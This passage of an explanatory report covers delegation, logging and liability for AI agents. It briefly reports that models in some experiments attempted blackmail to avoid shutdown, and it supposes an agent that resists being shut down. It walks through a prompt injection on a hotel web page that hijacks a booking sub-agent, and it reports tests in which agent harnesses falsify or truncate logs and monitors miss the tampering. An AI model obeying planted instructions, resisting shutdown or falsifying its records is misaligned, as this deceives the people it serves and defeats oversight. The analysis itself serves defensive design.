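Revoking a grant should also revoke every grant below it in the chain, but none above it. Suppose the engineer's client cancels the Chicago meeting at 10:20 and the engineer revokes her grant to the main agent. All three grants should stop working. If the main agent revokes the sub-agent's grant instead, the sub-agent and the booking agent should lose their authority, but the main agent should be able to keep looking for flights.

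One way to do this is to check the whole chain at every use. In *AgentCap* (2026), the verifier works back from the last grant to the first, checking the signature, the narrowing and the revocation status at each step, even if it has found the chain valid before. Another way is to pass the revocation down the chain. When a parent agent is deleted, the system in *xChk* (2026) revokes all the agents beneath it, along with their API keys. This suits sub-agents that exist to do one task, but not the outside booking agent, which has other customers. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that instead revokes the links between agents, so an agent that two chains share can keep working as long as one of them is valid.

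All of this is difficult if the service cannot get up-to-date information. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let a token's holder create a narrower version without contacting the issuer. This suits agents from companies that don't share a login system, but the engineer's provider may never learn that the booking agent's token exists. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved. Requiring every agent to get its narrower token from a central server would simplify revocation but slow delegation.

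Short expiry times reduce the damage from a missed revocation, but an agent can still do a lot in two hours. South suggests also limiting how many operations a token allows. In the Chicago case, a token valid for one booking would be enough. Revoking a token does not undo earlier actions, so someone still has to cancel the room that the booking agent reserved at 10:19. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may repeat an operation because it never received confirmation that the first attempt succeeded.

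### Chains that cross organisations

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along a chain of several agents trace authority back to the human principal. They said this was because no widely deployed token format carries a verifiable chain and services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If the start-up's grant uses the word "hotels" and the booking company's uses "lodging", the Lakeside's software can't determine whether the permission has narrowed, widened or stayed the same. Administrators can impose a single format and vocabulary within one organisation, where South considers existing OAuth tools adequate for simple agents.

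The gap was still open in late 2026, although many people were trying to close it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. By July, several dozen drafts covered some part of agent identity or delegation, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to apply existing standards to agents. An IETF working group had adopted that draft by September, which means the group will work on it, but a finished standard may still be far off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals agree on keeping the chain and narrowing it at each step, but warns against reading this as a settled consensus. Nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines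 while keeping the description understandable to users.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a cross-organisation design. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which can certify only that organisation's agents. To work together, two organisations exchange their authorities' public keys, so they need no higher authority. When a request arrives, the receiving organisation checks the sender's signature and certificate, then confirms that the agents involved are running an approved model, tools and system prompt. Further rules apply whenever an agent tries to read or change a database, and a signed log records what the system allows.

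Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations with offices like those of a university, and ran attacks on two of them. In one attack, the first organisation told the second to mark a student as graduated in the second's records. Without ATI, the second organisation's agent made the change and confirmed it. With ATI, the request passed the identity checks, but a rule against changes ordered from outside stopped the agent when it tried to write to the database.

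The test of ATI covered 14 kinds of attack on five AI models, with five wordings each and three repetitions. With ATI, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, while success on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 91% to 92%.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Secretly replaced model | 0% | 100% |
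| Unauthorised order to another organisation | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

The averages are rough, because Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the figures for three of the attacks instead of measuring them. On the other eleven, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that ATI did not target also moved by 10 to 25 points for no apparent reason. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old and small by the standards of late 2026, so current models might well refuse more attacks unaided. The models' age and size matter less for the checks that reached 100%, because those checks run in ordinary code and do not depend on the model.

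The experiment also leaves the Chicago problem mostly untested. All eight organisations ran inside one program, where a single monitor could see every step, so Nguyen and Husain left out delegation tokens. The simulation checked the requester's certificate only when the request entered the federation, not when it moved on to another organisation. A real hotel in Chicago has no such monitor and must rely on the tokens. ATI also cannot detect a stolen private key until somebody reports the theft and revokes the certificate.

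### Signed requests from web agents

Controls that depend on tokens don't apply to agents that use websites through a browser, as a person would. *Web Bot Auth* is an IETF project to let such agents sign their web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September draft, describes the protocol.

The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request the agent sends carries three extra headers (lines of technical information that accompany any web request). One contains the signature, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one gives the address where the website can find the keys. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature and can store the keys for next time. It can then admit, slow down or block the agent based on its key address, which is harder to fake than the name a program gives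 itself.

A signature has to cover only the site's name, the address of the keys and the time limits. Someone who captures a signed request to look at a fare could therefore reuse its signature to request something else from the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. An agent can prevent this reuse by also signing the page address, the type of request and a hash of the contents, but the draft does not require it to. Meunier and Major kept the requirements light to make the protocol easy to adopt for ordinary bots.

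A valid signature shows that the request came from a holder of a key published at that address. It does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless, and the protocol does not cover delegation. The airline could learn that the travel start-up's service had sent the request but would still need a delegation token to know that the engineer wanted the ticket. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. The protocol mainly helps honest agents identify themselves to sites.

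### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

Suppose that, before choosing the Lakeside, the sub-agent reads the web page of another hotel, the Harbour View. The owner has planted a prompt injection there, instructing AI agents to book the Harbour View ahead of all other hotels. The sub-agent obeys and grants the booking agent permission to spend up to $390 there. The chain is still valid, since every signature is genuine and each grant is narrower than the one before, and the payment goes through.

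Security researchers call the sub-agent in this story a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth does not prevent this, since it checks that a token is valid and carries the right permissions, but not why the agent is using them. The prompt-injection row in Nguyen and Husain's results shows the same thing. Whether an attack worked depended on the model; attacks always succeeded against two of the five models and failed 93% of the time against another.

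Narrow grants limit the loss. The Harbour View's owner can get at most $400 through the sub-agent, whereas an agent using the engineer's own login might have exposed everything in her account. South and colleagues argue for strict resource limits because such limits hold even when somebody has fooled the model. But these limits work less well when the harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. *Bounded Agents* observes that an agent allowed to read documents and send email can send a confidential document to a stranger, although each permission is reasonable by itself. Preventing that requires a rule about the combination, or a system that tracks where the information in each message came from.

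The credentials can also count against the victim afterwards. Liu and colleagues propose extra signatures partly to stop an agent from denying that it made a grant. At the Harbour View, the sub-agent did make the grant, and the signed chain leads back to the engineer. To show that somebody had tricked the sub-agent, she would need a record of what it read before it chose the hotel.

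## What do activity records show, and can they be trusted?

When the Harbour View tricked the engineer's sub-agent, a monitor might have detected the sudden change of hotel and paused the payment. An activity log might have let the engineer show afterwards why the sub-agent switched hotels.

### Stopping an action or reconstructing it

Real-time monitoring can stop an action without keeping a record of it, while an activity log preserves the evidence but doesn't stop anything. In their 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to the filter that deletes abusive messages in a chat app, and logging to the chat history. Business customers often want monitoring without logging. Some cloud providers already offered this in 2024, although Google's "no-logging" option still kept logs for 72 hours.

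A monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules, such as spending caps, banned tools and limits on sharing sensitive data. It can also look for patterns across agents. Prices that rise together may indicate that several sellers' agents are colluding, even if each price looks normal. But a monitor would probably have let the Harbour View booking through, because a $390 hotel room in Chicago was the kind of thing the sub-agent was supposed to buy.

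Logs are better suited to harms that nobody recognises at the time. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and then assesses their work. If the agent is biased, the pattern may take years to appear, and may be visible only when many companies are compared. Investigators would need logs that outlast the agent, and would have to link them to the logs of any agent that replaced it.

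Even a complete log may not be enough to detect the slowest harms. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that gradually narrow their users' choices without any single interaction looking harmful. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the choices users made with those they would have made without the agent, and a record of the agent's actions doesn't include the second set.

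Old logs can also help train monitors. Hu and colleagues converted records of agents' runs into standard sequences of events and trained programs to predict which runs would fail. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, one program gave a risk score of 0.52 to agents that kept clicking without typing anything, and 0.04 to agents that typed a relevant search. The warning about repeated clicking came, on average, 40% of the way through a run. These results are preliminary, and a monitor trained to predict failure may miss harmful runs that go smoothly, such as one in which a hijacked agent efficiently books the wrong hotel.

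One program can both monitor an agent's actions and log them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Aegis, which sits between an agent's model and its tools. Aegis allows each action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and keeps a signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

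### What a log entry should contain

A useful entry records:

- the instance that acted and its principal
- the parent task, meaning the larger task that this one serves
- the tool it called and the input it gave
- the permission it used
- the time
- the outcome, including errors and refusals.

Leaving one field out of a log can make a question impossible to answer. If the engineer's employer requires approval for every purchase but the log has no field for approvals, an investigator can't tell whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries the log has. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent was correcting a mistake or getting around the policy.

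When somebody has hijacked an agent, the most important evidence is what the agent read. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the passages that entered the model's context, rather than everything the agent could have looked up. The Harbour View's web address alone would not be enough, because the owner could remove the planted instruction the next day.

Investigators also need to know which version of the system was running. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to establish which model and prompt were in use and who approved them. This information is often scattered across emails, configuration files and other systems. The paper proposes recording approvals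 and exceptions in the same log as technical changes.

### Two agents and six entries

Here is an invented log of the Harbour View booking. Every entry names the engineer as principal. G2 is the main agent's grant to the sub-agent, and G3 is the sub-agent's grant to the booking agent.

| Entry | Time | Instance | Parent task | Tool and input | Permission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Sub-agent | Plan trip | Search for hotels | G2 | 12 found |
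| 2 | 10:04 | Sub-agent | Plan trip | Save shortlist | G2 | Lakeside first, Harbour View fifth |
| 3 | 10:05 | Sub-agent | Plan trip | Read Harbour View page | G2 | Page text stored |
| 4 | 10:06 | Sub-agent | Plan trip | Save shortlist | G2 | Harbour View first |
| 5 | 10:07 | Sub-agent | Plan trip | Delegate booking | G2 | G3 issued: Harbour View, up to $390 |
| 6 | 10:09 | Booking agent | Find hotel | Charge card $390 | G3 | Paid |

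An investigator would start with the charge and work backwards. The booking agent used G3, which the sub-agent had issued two minutes earlier, so the booking agent acted as instructed. The sub-agent ranked the Lakeside first at 10:04 and the Harbour View first at 10:06. In between, it read only the Harbour View's page, and the stored text of that page contains the planted instruction.

This is good evidence but not proof, since, as Ojewale and colleagues warn, a sequence of events doesn't establish what caused what. Perhaps the page also offered free breakfast. The investigator could rerun the sub-agent with the instruction removed and see what it chooses. Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

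κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where ω is the harm, τ is the course of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same course of events without party p's contribution. Suppose the sub-agent picks the Harbour View in nine of ten reruns with the instruction and one of ten without it. The hotel owner's contribution is then roughly 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Hu and colleagues treat κ as an ideal that reruns and other tests can only approximate. The model may have changed since the booking, for instance, or the other hotels may have changed their prices.

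The investigator could also ask the sub-agent why it switched hotels. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, records such explanations but never treats them as evidence of cause, because agents' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Suppose the travel start-up is embarrassed that its sub-agent fell for a simple trick, and deletes the planted instruction from entry 3. A *tamper-evident log* would allow others to detect the change. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

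h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. If the start-up replaces e_3 with an edited version, e_3′, the hashes become

h_3′ = H(h_2 || e_3′) ≠ h_3

h_4′ = H(h_3′ || e_4) ≠ h_4

and h_5 and h_6 change as well, although nobody has touched entries 4 to 6. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that it stops matching at entry 3. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks it. The technique goes back to work on time-stamping documents by Haber and Stornetta, according to a short history in *NovaFabric* (2026).

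The start-up could recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards and produce a new chain with no mismatches. One defence is to mix a secret key into each hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its software detected all 500 attempts, using five methods, to tamper with short logs of this kind. That result is expected if the forger doesn't have the key, but the start-up has it because it runs the log.

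A better defence against the start-up is to give someone else a copy of the latest hash. If the engineer's employer received h_6 at 10:10, the start-up can't later produce a different log that ends in the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, makes its latest hash available for this purpose. Without an outside copy, nobody could tell if an administrator had rewritten the whole log.

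Recomputing a very long chain takes time, so large logs often use a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left. Proving that an entry is in the log then takes about one hash per level, or 27 for 80 million entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites an older design by Crosby and Wallach that had 3-kilobyte proofs for a log of that size.

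Operators can also delete private data from a log while keeping it tamper-evident. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each entry's contents, so erasing the contents doesn't break it. An investigator could then confirm that the sub-agent had read a page at 10:05, but not what was on it. For harms that take years to notice, the deletion date may therefore matter more than the log's tamper evidence.

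### What a valid chain can hide

A hash chain does not reveal events that nobody recorded. If the start-up's software had not logged the Harbour View page, the remaining five entries would still have formed a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging system, explicitly does not aim for completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a single authenticated entry, together with a full list of the agent's permissions, can prove that the agent broke a rule. But a company's own log cannot prove that its agent never broke one, because leaving out a violation does not invalidate any signature.

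Cutting off the end of the log also leaves a valid chain. If the start-up deletes entries 5 and 6, the hashes of the first four still match. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor knows where the log should end. The employer's copy of h_6 would expose the missing entries. If the start-up lodged a hash only once an hour, it could still remove up to an hour of activity.

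Anyone who steals the signing key can add false entries or rewrite everything since the last lodged hash. Changing the key regularly and destroying old keys limits the damage. Schneier and Kelsey used this idea to protect entries written before a break-in, but it can't protect later ones.

### Why somebody else should keep the record

The agent is a particularly bad choice to keep its own log. A web page that can make it book the wrong hotel can also include an instruction to leave the page out of the log, and an agent with access to the log file might alter earlier entries. In practice, the log usually comes from the agent's *harness*, the part of the scaffolding that runs tools for the model. This is better, but the harness is still recording its own actions.

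Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much protection a hash chain offers when the software that writes the log falsifies it. They made a coding agent's harness omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28. They also audited 16 agent frameworks, using a language model to read the source code, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

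Logs can be wrong even when no one is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a popular coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs suggested a gap.

Dai and colleagues' solution is to keep a second log outside the harness. A separate program records all messages between the harness and the model, along with every process the harness starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the two logs. Anything found only in the outside log is an omission, and anything found only in the harness's log is a possible fabrication. With the rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, where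 it correctly flagged only the calls missing from SWE-agent's logs.

The second log needs to cover both the model and the computer. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the message record also showed a pass. The process record still contained the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the software test failed.

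The method is promising, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the main tests assumed that whoever ran the outside log was honest. If the start-up ran both logs, it could falsify both. The model provider's records offer another check, and in this experiment they matched the outside log for all 708 model calls. The bank and the booking company would also have records of the Chicago trip that the start-up can't edit.

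Keeping a log outside the agent need not slow it down much. In Nguyen and Husain's cross-organisation system, which keeps a signed, hash-chained log, all the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request. However, they describe the log as covering only allowed actions. An investigator would also want the refused ones, since a series of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

### Following a cause across agents

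A record with two agents and six entries is easy to read. With dozens of agents, investigators need *provenance*, a record of where each piece of data came from and what it influenced. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends a web standard that links data to the activities that produced it and the parties responsible. It adds prompts, model calls, responses and tools, so investigators can start from a bad result and follow the links back.

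The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. An agent chooses how to print each layer using simulation results and its own earlier decisions. A print can have thousands of layers, and a mistake in one can spread to those that follow. The provenance graph connects a flawed layer to the decisions, prompts and sensor readings that preceded it. The demonstration was preliminary, with the live connection between the sensors and the simulation still under development, so it doesn't show how often an investigator would find the right cause.

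*ExecWeave* (2026) warns that people take a line between two events in such a graph as evidence that one caused the other, so it labels the links its software has only inferred. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording cause and authority separately. In the Chicago case, the planted instruction caused the booking, but the authority for it came from the engineer. Investigators using a log that recorded only authority would trace the booking to her and miss the hotel's owner.

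Activity records often have gaps where work passes between agents. Aegis records which agent called a tool but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes systems in which every agent signs its own step, so that the chain of signatures both proves permission and records what happened. But this works only if every company involved takes part. The source of information also gets lost as agents reword it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists tracing evidence through summaries, memory and messages between agents as an open problem. If the sub-agent had told the main agent only that "the Harbour View is the best match", that sentence would not have pointed to the planted text.

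Even without a log, investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method that uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote each part of a joint document. Nian and colleagues report that it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in groups of four to six agents. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, accuracy was 22% to 24%, which is too low for assigning blame. The method also works only on text, so it can't show which agent took an action such as making a payment.

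### Does anyone read the logs?

Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous logging to produce millions of records, and leave how auditors use them to future research. People can read the log of a known incident, but there are too many records for them to read in search of unknown incidents, so most of the reading will have to be automatic.

AI models are already good at using an honest log to work out what went wrong. In Dai and colleagues' tests, three models identified the fault that a coding agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. They were much worse at noticing when a log had been altered. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered logs but also 42% of unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37% of altered logs. When the harness had left out one of the replies from the coding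 agent's model, neither of the two AI models tested could distinguish the incomplete logs from honest ones.

If falsified logs are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate means that most flags will be wrong. Suppose that 100 logs out of 100,000 are falsified. At Claude Sonnet 5's rates, a reviewer would catch 49 of them but also flag about 5,000 genuine logs, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. Similarly, if Aegis's 1.2% error rate held for a million harmless actions a day, people would have to check 12,000 false alarms daily.

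One way to reduce the load is to keep less detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* mentions recording full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But reading a hotel's web page looks low-risk, so a summary could omit the page text, which was the key evidence in this case. Automatic review also misses harms visible only in several companies' combined logs, such as collusion between agents, unless the companies share those logs.

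### Model deployment cards

Companies could also publish summaries. In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues proposed *model deployment cards*, regular reports by AI companies on how their models behave in use. Companies already publish system cards, but these rely mainly on tests before release, which can miss rare behaviour and effects on the economy.

The external part of a deployment card would cover customers' use of a company's models, including misuse, incidents reported to the police, successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and how often models cheat or mislead users. The internal part would cover the company's own use of its models. It might include agents' attempts to escape their restrictions or collude with one another, task success rates, and the number of employees with access to the model's weights.

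Hadfield and colleagues suggest publishing a card after each financial quarter, with some information available only to auditors or regulators. They think the cost would be modest because AI companies already have most of the data. They also hope that if one company starts, others will feel pressure to follow, so the practice could begin without a law.

Quarterly figures could reveal slow changes that no single log would show, such as a steady rise in cheating. They don't trace individual actions, so they would not help the engineer get her $390 back. They also depend on what each company looks for and how it counts. A company may report no escape attempts because its agents behave well or because its monitor is poor, and improving the monitor may make its model look worse. Comparing companies would require common definitions and the number of agent runs behind each count. Because each company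 would be reporting on itself, auditors would need a sample of the underlying logs, preferably including some that the company did not write.

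## What would registration add to liability?

A good log can show that the Harbour View's owner tricked the engineer's sub-agent, but it does not settle who pays if the owner has disappeared with the money. The engineer's employer, the travel start-up and the model's developer could each argue that one of the others should bear the loss. Registration would help victims find these parties, and some proposals would also make sure that one of them has money set aside. How much these measures would add depends on what existing law can already do.

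### Borrowing from the law of human agents

Common-law countries such as Britain and the United States have centuries of rules, known as agency law, about people who act on behalf of others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) thinks lawmakers could borrow from these rules, though he does not propose that courts apply them directly to AI agents.

Under the American rules, a principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its authority. The principal is also liable if its carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent caused the harm. Kolt suggests a similar rule for companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents. The engineer's employer might then recover its $390 by showing that the start-up knew its agents obeyed instructions on web pages and did nothing about it. Under agency law, an agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes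 that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. A delegation token could record that consent.

Some rules of agency law would have bad effects if lawmakers applied them to AI agents unchanged. A principal's liability usually depends on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. Agency law also expects more care from specialists. If courts held a medical agent to a higher standard than a general one, rich developers might stop making medical agents and leave them to companies with less money to spend on safety.

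Another difficulty is that principals answer only for foreseeable harm, and AI agents can behave in ways that nobody predicted. Blycha, Myint and colleagues reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than exactly how it came about. Published cases already show agents exceeding their instructions, so a deployer can hardly claim to be surprised when its own agent does the same. This is a good answer for mistaken purchases and deleted files, but it may not cover a kind of harm that no agent has caused before.

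Kolt would divide liability among the developer, deployer and user by considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. Both tests favour holding the companies liable rather than the engineer.

Kolt is more pessimistic about controlling the agent itself. Employers influence human agents by rewarding, watching and punishing them, but an AI agent has no salary to lose and does not fear prison. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever their programmers tell them to maximise, which need not be money. Developers could make agents value their own money, but then the agents' interests would conflict with those of the people they serve, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

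Monitoring is expensive when agents work faster than people can follow, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Dismissing an agent that runs something important may also cause losses.

Kolt adds that the usual problem with AI agents is incompetence, while incentives are designed to prevent disloyalty. A fine would not help a customer-service agent that gives the wrong answer because it has never seen the question before. This part of his argument is somewhat dated, because agents have become far more competent and, in some experiments, models have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, which incompetence does not explain. But his doubts about punishing software still hold, and they are a reason to aim liability at people and companies.

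### A defendant with an address

To sue, a victim needs the defendant's name and an address for delivering legal papers. Companies have to register both, so a customer can sue a company without finding its shareholders. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) wants AI agents to have public, durable and traceable identification for the same reason. She defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, organisation or product be known to a government agency before legally taking part in some activity.

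The consumer agents of mid-2025 didn't need registration, because users still had to type in their own names and card details for each purchase. An agent that works alone for several days may sign contracts with dozens of suppliers who never learn who sent it. Those suppliers could use a register to find out whom to sue. The register would not determine who ought to lose the lawsuit, which Hadfield treats as a separate choice. A legislature could make either the user or the developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

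Hadfield would have counterparties enforce registration. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new hire is legally allowed to work, as do banks that open accounts for unregistered companies. If businesses had to check agents in the same way, the government could revoke a dangerous agent's registration and cut off most of its economic value. Hadfield calls this a form of off-switch, but revocation would not stop the software from running, and it would take effect only as quickly as counterparties checked registrations.

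Hadfield notes that private schemes can manage relations only between parties that have joined them. A privately run version of the registry of pseudonyms that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would have the same limit. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has not joined any such scheme, so protecting strangers requires a public register.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three tiers:

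| Tier | What the operator does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Obtains a unique identifier for the agent | The legal system can see the agent |
| Standard | Registers the agent with a defined set of attributes | Legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive |
| Full | Posts a surety bond and accepts a contract for resolving disputes | Money and a procedure are ready if something goes wrong |

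With a surety bond, another company promises to pay claimants up to a fixed sum if the operator fails to, and can then try to recover the money from the operator. Werbach would run the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under set conditions. The dispute agreement would be a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. He expects the register to supply the information insurers need, so that registration and insurance would each lead to more of the other without a government mandate.

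The idea of combining a registry with insurance dates back to a 1996 article on liability for distributed AI, in which the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry". It would certify software agents, charge premiums according to their risk and pay for harm involving the certified ones. The proposal is a clear forerunner of Werbach's top tier. Karnow did not want agents to become defendants, and Kolt quotes his warning that treating them as independent legal entities would be a tempting way to absolve the humans involved.

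Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal *objects*, each tied to one or more identified legal persons. A car has a similar status, since it is registered but nobody can sue it. They also warn that if a legislature imposes strict liability before deployers have a practical way to manage and insure the risk, its size could discourage deployers from using agents at all.

### Why tracing isn't enough

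Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm. Its operator could remove the risk by spending $10,000 a year, for example on having a person approve large transactions. Society would gain, because the expected harm is 1% × $2 million = $20,000 a year. But the operator compares the $10,000 with what it expects to pay in damages:

expected liability = p × q × min(H, A)

Here p is the yearly chance of harm, q is the share of harms that victims trace to the operator, H is the size of the harm, and A is the money available to pay for it. The term min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A, since a court cannot collect more than A.

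| Share of harms traced | Money available | Expected liability per year | Does the $10,000 precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $4,000 | No |
| 80% | $2 million | $16,000 | Yes |
| 80% | $500,000 | $4,000 | No |
| 100% | $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 80% | $1.25 million | $10,000 | Breaks even |

With enough money available, raising the tracing rate from 20% to 80% changes the operator's decision. The switch comes at 50%. But if the operator has only $500,000, the benefit of better tracing disappears, and even a perfect ID system would not persuade it to buy the precaution. At an 80% tracing rate, the sum needed is

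A ≥ $10,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = $1.25 million

A bond or insurance therefore has to make at least $1.25 million available. If victims traced only 60% of harms, the figure would rise to about $1.67 million. Below 50%, no amount would be enough unless courts awarded more than the harm. A $1.25 million fund would deter carelessness but still leave the victim of a $2 million accident $750,000 short.

These figures are invented. Real operators rarely know their risks so exactly, and they may also be careful for the sake of their reputations. Still, the example shows why a register that records only names could do little about small operators, who can run powerful agents without owning much.

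Insurance provides the money for damages but may weaken the operator's incentive to take care, since the insurer pays for the accident. The incentive remains if the premium depends on whether the operator takes the precaution. For $2 million of cover at an 80% tracing rate, a fair premium would be $16,000 a year without the precaution and nothing with it, so the operator would save $6,000 a year after paying for the precaution. If the insurer can't tell careful operators from careless ones, it will charge both the same, and the saving disappears. Activity records could let the insurer check whether an operator takes the precaution.

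A register would also help insurers set prices, as Werbach hopes. If a thousand similar agents each have a 1% risk of an accident per year, an insurer can expect about ten accidents a year, but it can't calculate the accident rate without knowing how many agents there are.

His hope of avoiding a mandate is less convincing. The operator with $500,000 faces only $4,000 a year in expected liability. It would not willingly pay $16,000 for full cover, or $10,000 for the precaution that makes cover cheap, when most of the benefit would go to strangers. Limited liability would be a weak inducement because the operator has little to lose. Customers might insist on a bonded agent, but the people agents harm are often not customers.

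### Thin and thick identity

So far, the law has targeted a person or company behind the agent. This requires information that links an AI's action to a human principal, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call *thin identity* in *How to Count AIs*. They think the law will also need *thick identity*, which identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that courts can impose consequences on it.

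They compare an AI agent to an employee. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, a court may hold Walmart liable for poor supervision, but it would be odd if nobody could punish the employee, who knew his own plans and could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Similarly, a user who takes reasonable care often can't predict what an AI agent will do, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of having one.

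Punishing an agent requires knowing where it begins and ends. Arbel and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a man lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT-based service and sends small Qwen models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, the Qwen instances no longer exist. It is unclear whether the Claude instances were one agent or eighteen, or whether the GPT modules working with them were part of the same agent.

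Arbel and colleagues think that whether the law should treat two actors as one agent or two depends on their goals. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy whenever either succeeds, the law has to treat them as one, because punishing only one leaves the other free to carry on, and Anna may confess to Betty's crimes or give Betty her money before a court can seize it. Nobody can yet determine an AI's goals by inspecting its software.

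The proposed solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities. The first AI manager would receive a private key for the company and could issue narrower tokens to other AIs, much as the main agent did in the Chicago example. A public registry would store the company's keys and might list what each permits, so a bank could check within a fraction of a second that an agent is authorized to spend $10,000.

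Anything signed with one of these keys or tokens would be the company's own act. Ordinary companies can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside his job, but an A-corp could not. If an A-corp had booked the Harbour View, the booking would still have been its own act, even though somebody had tricked its sub-agent.

An A-corp would solve much of the thin identity problem because a victim would know which company had acted, what it owned and who owned it. This would be true whether or not the AIs inside have coherent goals. A legislature could also put similar duties on ordinary companies that use agents.

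### Would scarce resources hold a group of AIs together?

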